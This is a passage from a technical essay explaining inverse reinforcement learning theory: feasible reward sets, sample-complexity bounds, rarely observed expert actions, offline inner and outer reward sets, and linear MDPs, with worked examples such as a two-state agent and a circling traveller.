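To see how, suppose the agent spends 100 steps in $x$ or $y$ after the fork. With the true probability of 0.51, action $a$ can beat $b$ by as much as 4. The immediate rewards contribute at most 2, and the extra 1% chance of reaching $x$ contributes another 2 if each step is worth 1 in $x$ and $-1$ in $y$. An observer who estimates exactly one half thinks the two actions lead to the same future, so the largest possible lead is 2. If the observer requires a margin of 3, the true feasible set is non-empty and the estimated one is empty. (The paper's main text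 puts the estimate below one half. That would not work, because swapping the rewards of $x$ and $y$ would restore the margin. The proof uses exactly one half.)

### How many samples it takes

The paper also asks how much data an observer needs in the most convenient case, where they can try any action in any state at any step and see where it leads. The estimated set has to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, every algorithm needs, in the worst case, on the order of

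$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

samples, even if it already knows the expert's policy. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$.

The terms in the bracket come from two kinds of hard problem. In the first, one rival action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state. The observer has to identify that action, because its reward must be lower for the expert's choice to be optimal, and the number of samples this takes grows with $\log(1/\delta)$. In the second, each rival action makes some next states slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with $S$, and telling them apart takes a number of samples proportional to $S$.

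The second kind arises because the observer wants the whole feasible set. To test a single known reward, it is enough to estimate the average value of the next state, but a guarantee that covers every reward requires accurate probabilities for all next states at once.

The matching algorithm, US-IRL, samples every action in every state at every step once per round, and stops when its error bounds are all below $\epsilon$. Its guarantee matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors, so more selective sampling could not improve the worst-case rate by much. But the constants are large. For 25 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/32$, the explicit lower bound is about 114,000 samples and the upper bound is about 43 billion.

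Errors can also accumulate when an observer plans with an estimated reward. If the reward is accurate to within $\epsilon$, the resulting policy may still lose on the order of $H\epsilon$ under the true reward.

### Actions too rare to see

If the expert always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, the observer can learn the policy by looking once at each state and step. If the expert randomizes, one accurate record is enough to show that it uses an action, but the observer can't rule out an unrecorded action, however many records there are.

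Suppose the two-state agent is indifferent and switches in state 1 once in a thousand visits. An observer who watches 500 visits misses the switch 61% of the time. The observer would then report the half-plane, although the true feasible set contains only constants.

Metelli and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$. Any action the expert plays at all in a state, it plays with at least this probability. The chance of missing such an action in $n$ visits is at most $(1-\pi_{\min})^n$, which is below $\delta$ once

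$$n \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\bigl(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\bigr)}.$$

For one state and $\delta = 1\%$, this means 90 visits if the minimum is 5%, and about 4,600 if it is 0.1%. The paper proves a lower bound that grows in the same way and becomes infinite as $\pi_{\min}$ approaches zero. Without the assumption, no amount of data is enough. An expert who uses a second action once in a million visits can have a feasible set at distance 1 from that of an expert who never uses it, and the observer can't know in advance that a million visits are needed. (The published stopping rule for this case has an inequality reversed. As printed, it would let the algorithm stop only while it had too few visits.)

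The paper assumes that every record is accurate, but a known minimum can also help the observer identify stray records. If the minimum is 5%, an agent that really uses "switch" in state 1 has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of using it at most once in 500 visits. If "switch" is recorded only once in those visits, a slip or a clerical error is far more likely, so the observer has good reason to drop the record.

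### Data that nobody can add to

Usually the observer can't request more samples. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies an observer with a fixed set of recordings of the expert, who takes one action per state, and a second set from someone who may have explored more. If neither of them tried an action in some state, its effects there remain unknown even with unlimited recordings of this kind, so the exact feasible set can't be learned.

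The paper bounds the set of feasible rewards with an inner set and an outer set. A completion of the data is any full set of transition probabilities that agrees with the recorded ones. The inner set contains the rewards feasible under every completion, and the outer set contains those feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and the paper proves that no tighter bounds can be learned from the same data.

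Suppose the two-state agent starts in state 1 and always stays, and we have only recordings of this agent, so we don't know what "switch" does. If switching also keeps the agent in state 1, every state reward is feasible. If it can lead to state 2, a state reward is feasible only when $r(1) \ge r(2)$. The inner set is therefore the half-plane $r(1) \ge r(2)$, and the outer set contains every state reward. If another agent's recordings show that switching leads from state 1 to state 2, the outer set shrinks to the same half-plane.

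With finite data, the recorded probabilities are uncertain too. One of the paper's two algorithms, PIRLO, accounts for this by considering all transition probabilities within a margin of error. It produces an inner set and an outer set and, with high probability, the true feasible set contains the inner set and lies within the outer one. The observer can submit a reward and learn whether it is feasible, infeasible or undecided. At the fork, after 100 trials with an estimate of 0.51, a reasonable margin of error includes values above and below one half. Among state rewards, only those with $r(x) = r(y)$ would then be classified as feasible, and all others would be undecided.

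Recordings of the expert alone are of limited use, even with action rewards. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the inner set then gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might have exactly the same effects as the expert's, in which case only the immediate reward could make it worse. The inner set therefore excludes explanations in which the expert accepts a lower immediate reward for a higher reward later.

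One of the earlier rewards for the circling traveller, which gave −9 for leaving Berkeley and −2 for staying, was of this kind. We can't be sure from the traveller's recordings that this reward is feasible, because "stay" might also lead to San Francisco. Learning the effects of one untried action is enough. If they differ from the effects of the expert's action, some reward in the inner set gives a higher reward for the untried action.

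### Optimal everywhere, or only where the policy goes

The older definition of the feasible set requires the policy to be optimal in every state. This is a problem with fixed data because the expert's action is also unknown in any state missing from the recordings. The inner set must then allow for every action the expert might have taken there.

Lazzati and colleagues work out which rewards are still guaranteed to explain the expert's policy if the recordings miss at least one state at every step. The expert might have taken any action in a missed state, so all actions there must be optimal. The effects of these actions are also unknown. If two of them led to the same next state, they could be equally good only if their immediate rewards were equal. If they led to different next states, those states would also need to have the same value. Since any pair of next states is possible, all states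 must have the same value from the second step on.

The remaining rewards are what the paper calls "almost-constant". At each step, the agent receives the same reward for every action in every missed state and for the expert's action in every recorded state. Other actions in recorded states may give a lower reward but never a higher one. At the first step, however, the reward for the expert's action may differ between recorded starting states. What the observer has learned about where actions lead does not change this set of rewards.

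With action rewards, a version of the indicator reward remains feasible. It assigns $-1$ to departing from the expert in a recorded state and 0 to everything else. State rewards are the same for every action in a given state, so every feasible one is trivial.

The paper's new definition therefore uses a weaker condition, requiring only that the expert earn the highest possible return from where it starts. The two definitions agree if the expert reaches every state. For the agent that starts in state 1 and always stays there, the new definition enlarges the inner set from the constant state rewards to the half-plane.

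More generally, the new definition removes many cases in which only constants were feasible. Suppose a policy never reaches some state that another policy could reach. A reward of 1 in every state the policy visits and 0 elsewhere is then non-trivial, and the policy receives the maximum reward at every step. So with state rewards, a policy that has only trivial explanations must visit every state reachable from the start. The traveller's circle through three cities visits every such state, and constants are still its only explanation.

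That reward explains little, because it just lists the places the agent goes, much as the indicator reward lists the actions it takes. If a guard could enter five rooms but was seen in only four, the reward favors those four. The new definition is enough to reproduce the guard's rounds from the same starting point, but we would have no reason to trust the reward if the guard were placed in the fifth room.

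### When there are too many states to visit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common way to handle very large state spaces is to assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. The number of samples needed to find a good policy can then depend on $d$ instead of the number of states.

*Reward Compatibility* proves that, under this assumption, an observer must still query the expert's action in at least $S$ states in the worst case to learn the feasible set, even if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Linearity restricts the environment and the reward but not the policy, so the feasible set can still depend on a single state the observer has not queried, as in the earlier one-feature example. The result also holds for experts with a known degree of suboptimality.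 If the state space is continuous, no finite number of queries is enough.

An observer who already knows the expert's policy everywhere can avoid this dependence on $S$. Otherwise, the paper's remedy is to score individual rewards by the expert's regret. Estimating the transitions for this purpose in a linear problem takes on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

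samples, up to logarithmic factors. In small worlds with a separate entry for each state and action, the rate is the same as for the feasible set, $H^3SA(S + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$, so scoring saves nothing there. For fixed data the paper covers only these small worlds, and the number of recordings grows as the rarest recorded choice becomes rarer.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* offers an algorithm for fixed data in larger environments. But its two recovery theorems assume the demonstrators' occupancy measures are known, so they don't establish how many recordings would be enough.
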